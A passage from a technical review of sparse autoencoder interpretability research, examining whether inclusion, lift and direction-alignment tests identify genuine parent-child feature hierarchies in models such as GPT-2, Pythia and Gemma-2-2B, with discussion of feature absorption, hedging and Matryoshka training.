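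How researchers train the probe may also affect a parent's score. An SAE computes each feature's activation with an encoder direction, which is separate from the decoder direction. Cao and colleagues considered using the child's encoder direction instead of a probe. They rejected it because, in a simplified model with one parent and one child, it ends up almost perpendicular to the parent's decoder direction, so it can't distinguish good parents from bad ones. But the encoder direction largely determines when the child fires. As a probe gets better at predicting those firings, it could therefore move towards the encoder direction, which would lower a real parent's score.

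### Scores for the different designs

To compare designs, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from the more frequent half of each dictionary, since frequent features are more likely to have children. For each parent, they selected the five best children by a version of masked cosine similarity. In Tree SAEs, they also tested the children that the tree assigned. They then trained a probe for every child. A pair counted as hierarchical if both features were among the five in the whole dictionary that aligned best with the probe. The score is the share of pairs that passed.

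Tree SAEs did substantially better than the other three designs, whichever way Cao and colleagues selected the children. Selecting children by the tree's own links worked slightly better than selecting them by masked cosine similarity. Tree SAEs also did better than Matryoshka SAEs in dictionaries of about 6,000 and 49,000 features. In the other designs, masked cosine similarity often selected incoherent pairs.

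The top-five rule makes the score depend on the rest of the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has a separate feature for each of the seven weekdays, and their directions are similar. The probe for "Monday" might align best with these seven, which would put the time feature in eighth place. The pair would then fail even though Monday is a time expression. This puts designs with many similar features at a disadvantage. The Matching Pursuit SAE's features overlap more than those of the Top-k baseline, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that its parents are unrelated to their children.

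Tree SAEs also have an advantage because their training favours pairs that meet the condition. An ordinary SAE minimises the error of the full reconstruction. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs also minimise the error of the reconstruction that uses only the earlier levels. Cao and colleagues analyse the effect in their model of one parent and one child that always fire together. Let S_A and S_B be the cosines of the parent and child with the true direction of the child's concept. If the two decoder directions are perpendicular and both activations have their best values, the losses are

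ordinary loss = 1 − S_A² − S_B²

multi-level loss = (1 − S_A²) + (1 − S_A² − S_B²) = 2 − 2S_A² − S_B²

The extra term is the error that remains when only the parent is available. Three cases show what the two losses favour:

| Parent's cosine S_A | Child's cosine S_B | Reconstruction score | Ordinary loss | Multi-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
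| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss is the same in all three cases, so it does not penalize an unrelated parent. The multi-level loss is highest when the parent is unrelated, which explains why training tends to produce aligned parents. But it is lowest when the parent represents the child's concept completely and the child contributes nothing, which gives a reconstruction score of 0. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge this outcome. In a real dictionary, a parent with several different children can't point exactly at each child's concept, so training probably ends in a compromise.

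Matryoshka SAEs have the same kind of loss, but they don't guarantee that a parent fires whenever its child does, which the analysis assumes. The Tree SAE combines the loss with gating, so its high score shows that the method achieves its aim. The score is weaker evidence that the pairs are subtypes, because it measures the property that the training encourages. Cao and colleagues report that some of the tree's own pairs violate the reconstruction condition. The directions in those pairs don't match, even though inclusion is complete by design.

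In a side experiment on Tree SAEs, Cao and colleagues compared four versions of masked cosine similarity to see which selected the most pairs that passed. The best version ignored activation strengths and in effect ranked children by plain inclusion. The worst used strengths and also scaled the result by the features' highest activations, as in *Learning Multi-Level Features*, where the scaling is meant to reduce the influence of weak firings. This is the opposite of what the political child of the time feature might lead us to expect. Plain inclusion might not come first in a dictionary without gating, because in a Tree SAE an inclusion of exactly 1 can identify the children that the tree assigned, and the training pushed those pairs towards alignment.

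### Alignment without inclusion

The reconstruction condition also fails when used alone. In the same dictionary as the time feature, feature 4002 fires on tokens such as "Mon" and "Poly", which Cao and colleagues interpret as numerical prefixes. This feature aligned second most closely with the probe for "Monday", and the time feature came third, so direction alone would wrongly classify Monday as a kind of numerical prefix.

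This is probably because "Mon" is also the beginning of "Monday" and a common abbreviation for it, so the model may represent the tokens similarly. Both candidates are in the top five, so the scoring rule doesn't separate them either. Cao and colleagues therefore require both conditions. Inclusion is meant to ensure that the parent is broad enough to cover the child, and alignment that it is specific enough to share the child's meaning. They don't report the inclusion of the "Monday" feature in feature 4002, so the example supports the need for a second test but doesn't quite show that inclusion would have rejected the wrong parent.

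The two conditions tend to agree. Cao and colleagues took 100 random parents from the Top-k SAEs at each sparsity level and ranked each parent's children by inclusion, from first to twentieth. At all four levels, children with higher inclusion aligned better with the probe on average. These dictionaries have neither gating nor a multi-level loss, so this result is the paper's best evidence that inclusion carries some information about meaning. However, an average over 100 parents can still include many unrelated parent-child pairs.

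Part of the agreement is to be expected, because both conditions depend on the same firings. The simplest linear probe takes the average activation vector over the tokens where B fires and subtracts the average over the tokens where B is silent. If all the dictionary's directions were perpendicular, the parent's contribution to this difference would be

(average strength of A where B fires) − (average strength of A where B is silent)

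Suppose the time feature has an average strength of 6 on "Monday" tokens, 0.2 on political tokens and 0.05 on the rest. It would contribute about 5.95 to the "Monday" probe and 0.15 to the political one. On this simplified account, the reconstruction condition resembles an inclusion test that accounts for the parent's strength and subtracts its usual level. This would explain why the condition rejects parents that fire weakly and parents that are active almost everywhere. Directions in real dictionaries overlap, so a feature like 4002 can align with a probe without firing on most of the child's tokens.

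By the same calculation, some errors would probably remain. A "jazz" feature probably fires strongly on mentions of John Coltrane and rarely on other text, so it would contribute a lot to the probe for Coltrane. The pair could have full inclusion and a high reconstruction score, although Coltrane is not a kind of jazz. A feature for cars and one for steering wheels could pass for the same reason. Cao and colleagues designed the condition to remove parents unrelated to their children and did not test it on parts or shared topics.

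## Pythia features: containment after a correction for frequency

Cao and colleagues used directions to reject unrelated parents. A simpler correction is lift, which needs only the firing counts:

lift = P(A|B) ÷ P(A) = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))

A lift of 1 means that A fires on B's tokens no more often than on tokens in general.

Since inclusion can't exceed 1, lift can't exceed 1/P(A). A cutoff of 2 therefore excludes every parent that fires on more than half of all tokens. This includes legitimate parents, such as a feature for English prose in a mostly English corpus. For less frequent parents, the cutoff is easy to pass:

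| Parent and child | P(A) | Inclusion | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dense parent, unrelated child | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 feature 3098 and its unrelated children | 0.20 | 1 | 5.0 |
| "Animal" and "dog" (invented counts) | 0.05 | 0.96 | 19.2 |

Feature 3098 passes with all its unrelated children. The "time" feature that covered party names would pass even more easily, because it is rarer and full inclusion gives a rarer parent a higher lift.

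Lift values are also hard to compare between parents. Shaikh, McNicholas and colleagues (2013), in *Standardizing Interestingness Measures for Association Rules*, point out that a lift of 1.95 is almost the maximum for an item with a rate of 0.5, but far below the maximum of 10 for an item with a rate of 0.1. They suggest rescaling lift by its possible range. If we take that range to be from 0 to 1/P(A), the rescaled value is lift × P(A), which equals inclusion. Researchers therefore need both inclusion, which measures how completely A covers B, and lift, which measures how far this exceeds chance. Lift is the same whichever feature is treated as the parent, so the choice of parent still depends on which feature fires more often.

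When both features are rare, a high lift can arise by chance. Two independent features with 100 firings each in 20,000 tokens would both fire on half a token on average. They have about a 9% chance of sharing two or more tokens, which gives a lift of at least 4. Hahsler and Hornik (2008), in *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules*, simulated 9,715 shopping baskets in which customers chose among 169 kinds of product independently. Even after they dropped pairs found in fewer than 0.1% of baskets, 50 rules linking one product to another had a lift above 2.

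### A high lift from a shared context

Two properties can have high inclusion and high lift without one being a subtype of the other. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, had a language model propose properties that tend to occur in the same documents of the Pile, a large public text collection. A language model then checked which documents had each property. One pair was medical studies and animal models used in research. Of the documents with animal models, 95.1% were also medical studies, while only 27.8% of the medical studies had animal models. An animal model is not a kind of medical study, but the pair shows the asymmetry that is usual for a subtype and its parent.

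Jiang and colleagues report a score of 0.701 for this pair on a measure that divides the logarithm of lift by −log P(A and B). From this score and the two percentages, we can work out how common each property is. In 10,000 documents, about 418 would be medical studies, 122 would have animal models, and 116 would have both. The lift is

(116 ÷ 122) ÷ (418 ÷ 10,000) = 0.951 ÷ 0.0418 ≈ 23

This lift is higher than the one for "dog" and "animal" in the table. But an animal model, such as a mouse bred to develop a disease, is something researchers use in a study, not a kind of study. We could make the child a kind of study by relabelling it "study that uses animals", and the counts fit both labels equally well.

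These figures describe whole documents, but Jiang and colleagues found similar links between SAE features. Features for a question-and-answer format occurred with features for software, and features for biography with features for category labels. They traced the first link to StackExchange-style discussions and the second to Wikipedia articles, both major sources of text in the Pile. Such links have high lift because of where the text came from.

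### How the Pythia graph was built

Stecher and colleagues also used text from the Pile to study Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two open language models with snapshots saved throughout training. They trained a separate Top-k SAE on each of four layers at each of seven snapshots, with 32 features active per token. They looked for features whose firing pattern persisted from one snapshot to the next. In Pythia-160M, 51 features persisted in at least four of the six snapshots after the start of training. These "persistent carriers" and the features below them form the main structure of the graph, which by the end of training included 1,535 of the model's 2,408 active features.

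A link from feature A in one layer to feature B in a later layer has to meet four conditions:

- The inclusion of B in A reaches a cutoff, which they set for each snapshot so that chance should produce no more than ten links.
- The lift is above 2.
- A fires on more tokens than B.
- The link holds in at least 80% of 30 bootstrap resamples.

A bootstrap resample draws positions at random from the original 20,000, with repeats, and the test runs again on the new sample. Resampling removes links that only just pass. With 100 firings and an inclusion cutoff of 0.9, for example, a child would need an observed inclusion of about 0.92 to pass in 80% of resamples. But a child with no exceptions in the original sample will have none in any resample, so the earlier bound of about three exceptions per hundred firings still applies.

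The lift condition may be much weaker than it looks. An appendix gives the formula as P(A|B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B)), which divides by the child's firing rate twice, because P(A|B) already includes that division. Two independent features would score 1/P(B) and pass the cutoff of 2 whenever the child fires on fewer than half of all tokens. This may be only a misprint, but if the analysis used the printed formula, the inclusion cutoff provided almost all of the control for frequency.

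Comparing different layers is also difficult because a model often carries the same information from one layer to the next. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, measured inclusion between adjacent layers of GPT-2 small on 10 million tokens. They found many duplicates, including a feature for panic that reappeared through six layers. A copy that fires slightly less often than the original could meet all four conditions above. Other links were plausibly between a feature and its subtype. For example, one feature responded to "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a feature two layers later responded only to evidence in court.

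### Predictive and taxonomic links

To classify the links in the hierarchy, Stecher and colleagues compared the eight tokens that most strongly activate each feature. They called a link taxonomic if the two features shared at least four of these tokens, and predictive otherwise. The table gives their results for Pythia-160M, with the number of taxonomic links calculated from the percentages.

| Links | Total | Predictive | Taxonomic |
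|---|---|---|---|
| In the main structure | 916 | 99.6% | About 4 |
| Elsewhere | 3,409 | 95.2% | About 164 |

In the main structure, linked features shared less than half a token out of eight on average. Leaving out the 50 most common tokens changed the predictive share by less than 0.3 percentage points, so very common tokens don't explain the result. Stecher and colleagues conclude that one feature usually predicts the context in which another fires, without strictly subsuming that other feature.

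They illustrate this with feature 4795 in layer 8, which responds most strongly to words that open a sentence and frame what follows, such as "If", "However" and "Following". It has 15 direct descendants. These are some of them:

| Descendant | Some of its top tokens | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, 17144 | Its, However, grid | Words of concession that open a sentence |
| Layer 2, 46887 | we, content, 6 | Continuation within a paragraph |
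| Layer 2, 48496 | #, us, of | Hashtags and function words |
| Layer 5, 10272 | crime, brew, played, crowned | Past-tense verbs in narratives |
| Layer 8, 15916 | thing, now, approximate, develop | Verbs for actions in the near future |

Stecher and colleagues judged only three of the descendants to be genuine specialisations of the parent. The others are there "for distributional reasons". The example also departs from the published rule, under which a parent in layer 8 should have no children in layers 2, 5 or 8.

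A feature for past-tense verbs can be nested in feature 4795 only if feature 4795 also fires on most of those verbs. The label "sentence-opening connectives" therefore describes feature 4795's strongest firings and leaves out many others. Stecher and colleagues count any activation above 0.000001 as a firing, so very weak responses also count toward inclusion, as they did for the time feature and the party names.

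### Why the eight-token rule is too strict

A real subtype could easily fail the taxonomic test. An "animal" feature might respond most strongly to "animal", "creature" and "wildlife", and a "dog" feature to "dog", "puppy" and "hound". If the animal feature also fires on every mention of a dog, but less strongly, inclusion is complete even though the two features share no top tokens. The test leaves out nearly all of a broad feature's activity. In Pythia-410M, the median feature with at least ten descendants fires on 4.8% of tokens, or 960 times in the sample, and the eight strongest firings are less than 1% of that total.

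The rule also limits how many subtypes a parent can have. Each child needs four of the parent's eight top tokens, so at most two children can pass if no two children share a top token. If feature 4795 had 15 perfect subtypes with no top tokens in common, the rule would classify at least 13 of them as predictive. This limit matters most for parents with many children. It may explain part of the gap between 99.6% and 95.2%, since the main structure is built around broad features.

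Stecher and colleagues' reading of the example suggests that the rule misses real subtypes. They accepted three of 15 direct descendants (20%), while the rule accepted about four links in the whole main structure. Feature 17144 looks like one of the specialisations, but the only listed token it shares with feature 4795 is "However". The rule can also accept links that aren't subtypes, because a copy of a feature in a later layer would have the same top tokens and count as taxonomic.

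The 99.6% figure therefore probably overstates how often inclusion fails to find subtypes. The 20% isn't a reliable estimate either, since it comes from one example that Stecher and colleagues chose for its many descendants and clear label. Even so, 12 of the 15 descendants in that example passed the inclusion test without being subtypes.

### Short training and aligned directions

The results are also uncertain because the dictionaries may be of low quality. Each SAE was trained for 4,000 steps on batches of 64, which is 256,000 tokens, although an appendix gives the total as 128,000. *SAEBench* (2025) used 500 million tokens for each of its SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) lists a public SAE for Pythia-160M, also with 32 active features, that was trained on 8.2 billion tokens.

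The dictionaries for Pythia-160M have about 49,000 features. Training used 256,000 tokens and 32 features fired on each, so the average feature fired only about 170 times. Some features may therefore still have been mixtures of unrelated patterns, which would explain top tokens such as "crime", "brew" and "crowned". Mixed features would share fewer top tokens with their parents and raise the predictive share. Stecher and colleagues could not label 12 of the 51 carriers. Those 12, like feature 3098, can't support a subtype claim.

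Repeating the work with other random seeds changed the number of carriers by no more than 12%. The work was also repeated with a longer-trained SAE. These checks support the claims that the carriers exist and that they appear early in training, but they don't test whether a link joins a kind to its subtype.

The features' directions provide some independent evidence that the links are meaningful. In Pythia-410M, the median absolute cosine between the decoder directions of linked features was 0.43, which was 4.3 times the median for unlinked carriers from the same pairs of layers. Firing together doesn't guarantee such alignment. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that features from two dictionaries for the same layer can fire in exact proportion and still have perpendicular directions, or have identical directions and never fire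 together.

The alignment makes it unlikely that the links come only from frequency or sampling noise. But a copied feature would also be aligned with its original, and features for medical studies and laboratory mice might be too, if the model represents them as related subjects. After the controls for frequency and noise, the links are evidence that two features occur in associated contexts, which is a weaker relation than subsumption.

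## First-letter features: real subtypes that fail the inclusion test

The doubtful pairs so far passed the inclusion test without being subtypes, but the test can also reject a real subtype. Cao and colleagues call inclusion a "necessary but insufficient" condition for a parent-child relation. Their GPT-2 examples show why it is insufficient, and absorption is a reason to doubt that it is necessary.

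In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found the effect in features for the first letters of words and named it. First letters suit the question because spelling alone determines whether one category is a subtype of another. The word "short" starts with S, so "the token *short*" is a subtype of "tokens that start with S" regardless of how any feature activates.

### One firing instead of two

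Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and "short" by a perpendicular direction w, both of length 1. On the token "short", the activation vector is s + w. A dictionary with one feature for each concept can rebuild this vector in two ways:

| | "Starts with S" feature adds | "Short" feature adds | Total | Firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | s | w | s + w | 2 |
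| Absorption | Nothing | s + w | s + w | 1 |

The word "short" always starts with S, so the "short" feature can supply the S direction itself, and the reconstruction is perfect whether or not the first-letter feature also fires. Training penalises total activation or limits the number of firings, so it favours absorption, in which the "short" feature fires without the first-letter feature.

Chanin and colleagues prove this by letting absorption vary from none (δ = 0) to complete (δ = 1). On the child's tokens, the parent fires with strength 1 − δ and the child adds w + δs. The sum is (1 − δ)s + w + δs, which equals s + w for every δ. The average total activation is

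(share of inputs with parent and child) × (2 − δ) + (share with the parent alone)

In their artificial data, the parent concept is present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always together with the parent. The average is therefore 0.05 × (2 − δ) + 0.20:

| δ | Parent's strength on the child's inputs | Average total activation | Inclusion of child in parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 1 |
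| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.255 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

Training pushes the dictionary towards the last row. With a firing threshold of zero, inclusion stays at 1 until absorption is complete, when both inclusion and lift fall to 0. The counts for "short" and "starts with S" then look like those for mutually exclusive concepts, such as "cat" and "dog".

The proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer as it takes on the S direction. Many SAEs fix the length of these vectors at 1, so the child's activation has to rise to √2 instead. The average total becomes 0.05 × 1.41 + 0.20, or about 0.271. The reduction is smaller, but absorption still gives a lower total than keeping the features separate.

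Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features, one firing on 25% of inputs and three on 5% each. When all four fired independently, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly. They then made one rare feature (the child) fire only when the common one (the parent) did, without changing the child's overall rate. The SAE's parent feature now fired only when the child was absent, and its child feature's direction was a mixture of the true parent and child directions. The other two features were unaffected. Absorption also occurred in a similar test with an SAE that limits the number of firings, because each firing that absorption saves leaves room for another feature to fire.

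Absorption can also be partial. When the common feature's strength varied, the learned parent still fired on some of the shared inputs. Its activation was 0.22 when the true strength was 1.00, 0.12 when the true strength was 0.90, and zero when the true strength was 0.75. Measured inclusion would then depend on how strongly the parent concept is present in the sample.

In another variant, the rare feature fired without the common one 5% of the time. The learned parent's strength on shared inputs still fell, to 0.67. A strong association was enough to weaken the parent, so signs of absorption don't prove that one feature is a true subtype of another.

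### Spelling in a real model

For the main experiments, Chanin and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model. Their prompts gave examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vectors at that word's token. They then chose the feature whose encoder direction was closest to each letter's probe as that letter's main feature.

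In one dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 detects an initial S with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) with recall (the share of S tokens on which the feature fires). Feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, fires instead. Feature 1085's cosine with the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but on "short" it activates about five times as strongly as feature 6510 usually does, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

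To test whether the model uses this contribution, they set feature 1085 to zero. This reduced the model's preference for S over the other letters far more than removing any other feature did. The effect disappeared when they repeated the test after removing the part of feature 1085's direction that lies along the S probe. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the "short" feature.

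Feature 1085 is a clear case of a subtype that fails the inclusion test on the token that defines it. Chanin and colleagues show this for "short" in lower case with a leading space. The main feature might still fire on other variants, such as "SHORT", so inclusion over all of feature 1085's tokens could be above zero.

### Measuring the absorption rate

The absorption rate estimates how often this happens. Chanin and colleagues compute it for each letter in four steps:

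1. Find the letter's main features, adding another one only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splits, such as separate features for "L" and "l".
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these features fires.
3. Remove each active feature in turn and measure the effect on the model's answer. A token counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next feature by at least 1.0 on the scale of the model's output scores.
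4. Divide the absorbed tokens by all the tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The rate is conservative because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the first-letter feature together. Even so, every SAE tested showed absorption, including those for two other models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Larger and sparser dictionaries had higher rates.

*A is for Absorption* gives the rates only as curves, but two later studies give numbers for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* compares autoencoder designs at the same size and sparsity, and Zhang and colleagues compare sparsity levels. They check how much of the letter's direction another feature supplies, rather than removing features, so the two studies' numbers are only roughly comparable.

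| Source | Dictionary | Features firing per token | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Multi-Level Features* | BatchTopK, 65,536 features | 40 | 0.49 |
| *Learning Multi-Level Features* | Matryoshka, 65,536 features | 40 | 0.05 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Top-k, about 65,000 features | 20 to 40 | 0.22 to 0.32 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Top-k, all sizes | 160 or more | At most 0.024 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ReLU, all sizes | 18 to 694 | At most 0.078 |

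BatchTopK is a version of Top-k that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, and ReLU SAEs use a sparsity penalty instead of a limit. A low rate doesn't always mean that the parent fires wherever it should. In the sparsest ReLU dictionaries, the letter features fired on only 9% to 70% of their letter's tokens, and usually no other feature replaced them on the rest.

An average rate can also hide complete failures. If 5% of the tokens for a letter are absorbed and they all belong to a few word features, the letter feature is almost never active when those features are, while every other word feature is unaffected.

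*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) later extended the measurement beyond spelling to families of concepts in GPT-2. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, derives how strong the sparsity penalty must be before representing a family of concepts by its parent alone gives a lower loss than representing each child.

### Inclusion at three sparsity levels

Allowing more features to fire makes absorption rarer but also changes what the parent feature detects. Zhang and colleagues measured this in Top-k dictionaries with about 65,000 features. They counted a feature as a letter's child if at least half of the tokens it fired on started with that letter.

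| | 40 firings per token | 160 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the parent fires when a child fires | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Share of the letter's tokens where only a child fires | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Precision of the main letter feature | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Letters with at least half their tokens covered by that feature | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

At 640 firings, inclusion is almost complete, but the parent fires on at least half the tokens starting with each of about nine letters. A parent this dense would include many features regardless of their letter. At 40 firings, the parent is much more precise but misses most of its children's firings. Some of those misses are correct, because up to half of a child's tokens may start with another letter.

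Raising the limit on firings slightly would not fix most of these misses. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens where a child fired and the parent did not. With a limit of 20, the parent had a positive score on 85% to 96% of these tokens, so it would have fired without the limit. But with limits of 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, far below the cutoff.

### Ordering features by their firing sets

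Zhang and colleagues also studied absorption with formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that orders concepts by the sets of objects they cover. Their objects were the 168,964 tokens in Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary that consist only of English letters. They ran each token through the model after two lines of first-letter examples and recorded which features fired in 36 SAEs.

Feature B lies below feature A in the inclusion ordering if A fires on at least 70% of the tokens where B fires. If neither feature lies below the other, the two are incomparable. "Dog" should lie below "animal", while "dog" and "cat" should be incomparable.

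Zhang and colleagues called a feature absorbing if it supplied a letter's direction in place of the letter's own features on at least three test tokens. They found 7,067 absorbing features in 31 of the SAEs. None lay below its parent, and all but about one (99.99%) were incomparable with it. About half of the absorbing features' tokens did not start with the relevant letter. They conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other.

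The 99.99% figure is weak support for this conclusion. A feature counts as absorbing because it fires on tokens where its parent does not, and those same tokens count against it in the ordering. Even a true subtype like "short" would therefore be incomparable with its parent if absorption were complete.

The share of a feature's tokens that don't start with the letter is better evidence because it depends on spelling, not on when the parent fires. In one dictionary, the main S feature fails to fire on 682 test tokens that start with S, and feature 2108 absorbs 306 of them. Feature 2108 fires on 4,379 tokens, but only 56% of them start with S. Most of the others contain "st" elsewhere, as in "estanding" and "RestController".

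| Child feature | Tokens that start with S | Parent on the absorbed tokens | Subtype of "starts with S"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1085, variants of "short" | All, if the label is right | Silent | Yes |
| 2108, the letters "st" | 56% | Silent | No |

Many other absorbing features respond to a word and its translations, such as "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor". A feature for the idea of love is not a subtype of "starts with L", so the inclusion test correctly rejects it. We can't infer from the average of one half how many of the 7,067 features respond only to words that start with their letter, so the number of true subtypes is unknown. A researcher could check each feature by spelling, but would first have to label the inputs to check "dog" and "animal" features.

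### Starting from known subtypes

Another test by Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem by starting from pairs of concepts in which one is certain to contain the other, such as tokens that start with "t" and tokens that start with "tw". They represented each concept with the feature that fired least often among those that fired on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. They made 58,104 comparisons across the 36 SAEs.

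Only 0.8% of the pairs had nested features. The same feature represented both concepts in 39% of pairs, and the two features were incomparable in 29%. Most of the rest had no suitable feature for the broader concept. Among the nested and incomparable pairs, about 3% kept the order that spelling guarantees.

Chance doesn't explain the failures. For prefixes like "tw", 27% of pairs were incomparable, compared with 1.4% when random subsets of the same size replaced the narrower concept. The pattern also appeared in word meanings, where lists such as the weekdays were incomparable with broader groups such as "time" in 60% of pairs, compared with 13% for random subsets.

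However, these failures depend partly on how the method chooses features. Letter features in these dictionaries often respond to a letter near the start of a token, so features for both "t" and "w" can cover the "tw" tokens. The method chooses the "w" feature to represent "tw" because it fires less often, and as expected, this feature doesn't lie below the one for "t". Ordering features by their firings can therefore misplace a real subtype, but a dedicated "tw" feature might still pass the test.

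### When the ordering finds real kinds

The same ordering also produced some of the better evidence for inclusion. Zhang and colleagues paired each child feature with the least frequent feature above it. A language model wrote a short rule for each feature and then applied the rules to new tokens. A pair passed if the parent's rule matched the child's tokens and the child's rule did not match the parent's other tokens.

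| Share of tokens on which the parent fires | Pairs tested | Passed | Passed with an unrelated parent of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% | 0% |
| 1% to 10% | 37 | 32% | 0% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% | 0% |

The features for Reuters and CNN, for example, both lay below a feature for news media. With only 40 pairs in the first row, the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 82%. But 87% of child features had a parent in the last row. Even if all the others had a parent in the first row, only about 12% of the links in the whole ordering would pass.

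The high rate for specific parents may partly reflect the inputs. Each input placed a vocabulary token after a short, fixed type of prompt, so two features could not overlap just because their words appear in the same articles. In ordinary text, shared topics would add such overlaps, and the test could also pass shared-topic pairs such as jazz and Coltrane.

### Whether Matryoshka training restores inclusion

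The nested loss of a Matryoshka SAE penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a "starts with S" feature but no "short" feature. If "starts with S" doesn't fire on "short", that dictionary's reconstruction of "short" will lack the S direction.

We can add this cost to the earlier calculation. Take a first level that contains only the parent and a second level that contains both features, and let λ be the weight of the sparsity penalty. On the child's inputs, the first level misses w and a share δ of s, so its squared error is 1 + δ². Adding the penalties for both levels gives

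1 + δ² + λ(1 − δ) + λ(2 − δ) = 1 + δ² + λ(3 − 2δ)

This loss is lowest at δ = λ, while the ordinary loss is lowest at δ = 1. If λ is 0.1, the parent keeps 90% of its strength on the child's inputs, and inclusion returns to 1.

The experiments in *Learning Multi-Level Features* fit this account. On artificial data, parent features kept firing alongside their children in a Matryoshka SAE but not in a standard SAE. For a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-feature dictionary had a feature for female words that fired on "Lily". The corresponding feature in a 1,000-feature dictionary did not fire on "Lily", because a separate "Lily" feature had appeared. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both a "Lily" feature and a female-words feature that still fired on the name.

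On Gemma-2-2B, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, while the share of variance that the SAE explained fell only from 72% to 70%. The remaining absorption may come from parents and children that share a level, because the nested loss protects a parent only from children in later levels.

### Feature hedging

Matryoshka training has another side effect. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary too small to represent two correlated features separately tends to mix them. In the paper's simplest test, an SAE with one feature had to represent a parent and a child that was present on 20% of the parent's inputs. The learned feature was mostly the parent's direction with some of the child's mixed in, because this gave a lower reconstruction error than the parent's direction alone.

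| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | Both parent and child | Only one of the two |
| Cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relation required | A hierarchy, or nearly one | Any correlation |
| Worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |
| Parent's response to the child's direction | Weaker | Stronger, if the correlation is positive |

The first levels of a Matryoshka SAE are very small dictionaries, so they are prone to hedging. This could create inclusion that the underlying concepts don't have. In another of their tests, feature 2 was present on 20% of the inputs that had feature 1 and on 10% of the others. Feature 1 was present on 25% of all inputs, so the true inclusion of feature 2 in feature 1 is

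(0.25 × 0.20) ÷ (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.10) = 0.05 ÷ 0.125 = 0.40

If the learned version of feature 1 includes enough of feature 2 to fire wherever feature 2 is present, the measured inclusion is 1. For example, an early "field" feature that had picked up part of "cow" might also fire on cows in barns. In the test, a strong sparsity penalty prevented this mixing by discouraging the extra firings. BatchTopK SAEs don't have that penalty, and on Gemma-2-2B they showed more hedging than SAEs that do.

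*Feature Hedging* also tests dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 features to each and training them further. An old feature that had been mixed with a new one should then lose some of the new feature's direction. All the dictionaries showed some hedging, and those with 4,096 features or fewer showed much more.

Absorption weakens the parent's response to its children and hedging strengthens it, so the two can partly cancel out. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. On artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0 produced absorption, a very high weight produced hedging, and a weight of 0.25 recovered the features almost perfectly. On Gemma-2-2B, several measures were best when each dictionary had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. But no single weighting can balance every parent-child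 pair, so whether a child passes the inclusion test may depend on the weighting the researcher chose before training.

### Hierarchies that inclusion defines

Much of this work assumes that inclusion and hierarchy are linked, which a subtype claim needs to establish. Chanin and colleagues say two features form a hierarchy if the parent fires whenever the child does. *SynthSAEBench* builds the same condition into its data.

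The benchmark has 16,384 artificial features whose directions and firings are known, and 10,880 of them belong to 128 trees. At most one child of a parent can fire at a time, as with "dog" and "bird". Researchers train SAEs with 4,096 features on this data and check how well each learned feature detects the true feature it matches best. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88, but linear probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.97.

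These scores measure how well a dictionary recovers features from data in which some firings are nested. They can't show that nested firings indicate a subtype, because the benchmark's directions are random vectors and the concepts are only names for them. Renaming "dog" and "animal" to "steering wheel" and "car" wouldn't change any score.

The first-letter task is less circular because spelling determines which words belong under S, regardless of when the features activate. It starts from known subtypes and tests whether inclusion follows, so it bears on the first distributional inclusion hypothesis but not the second.

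## Six dictionary designs compared on several hierarchy requirements

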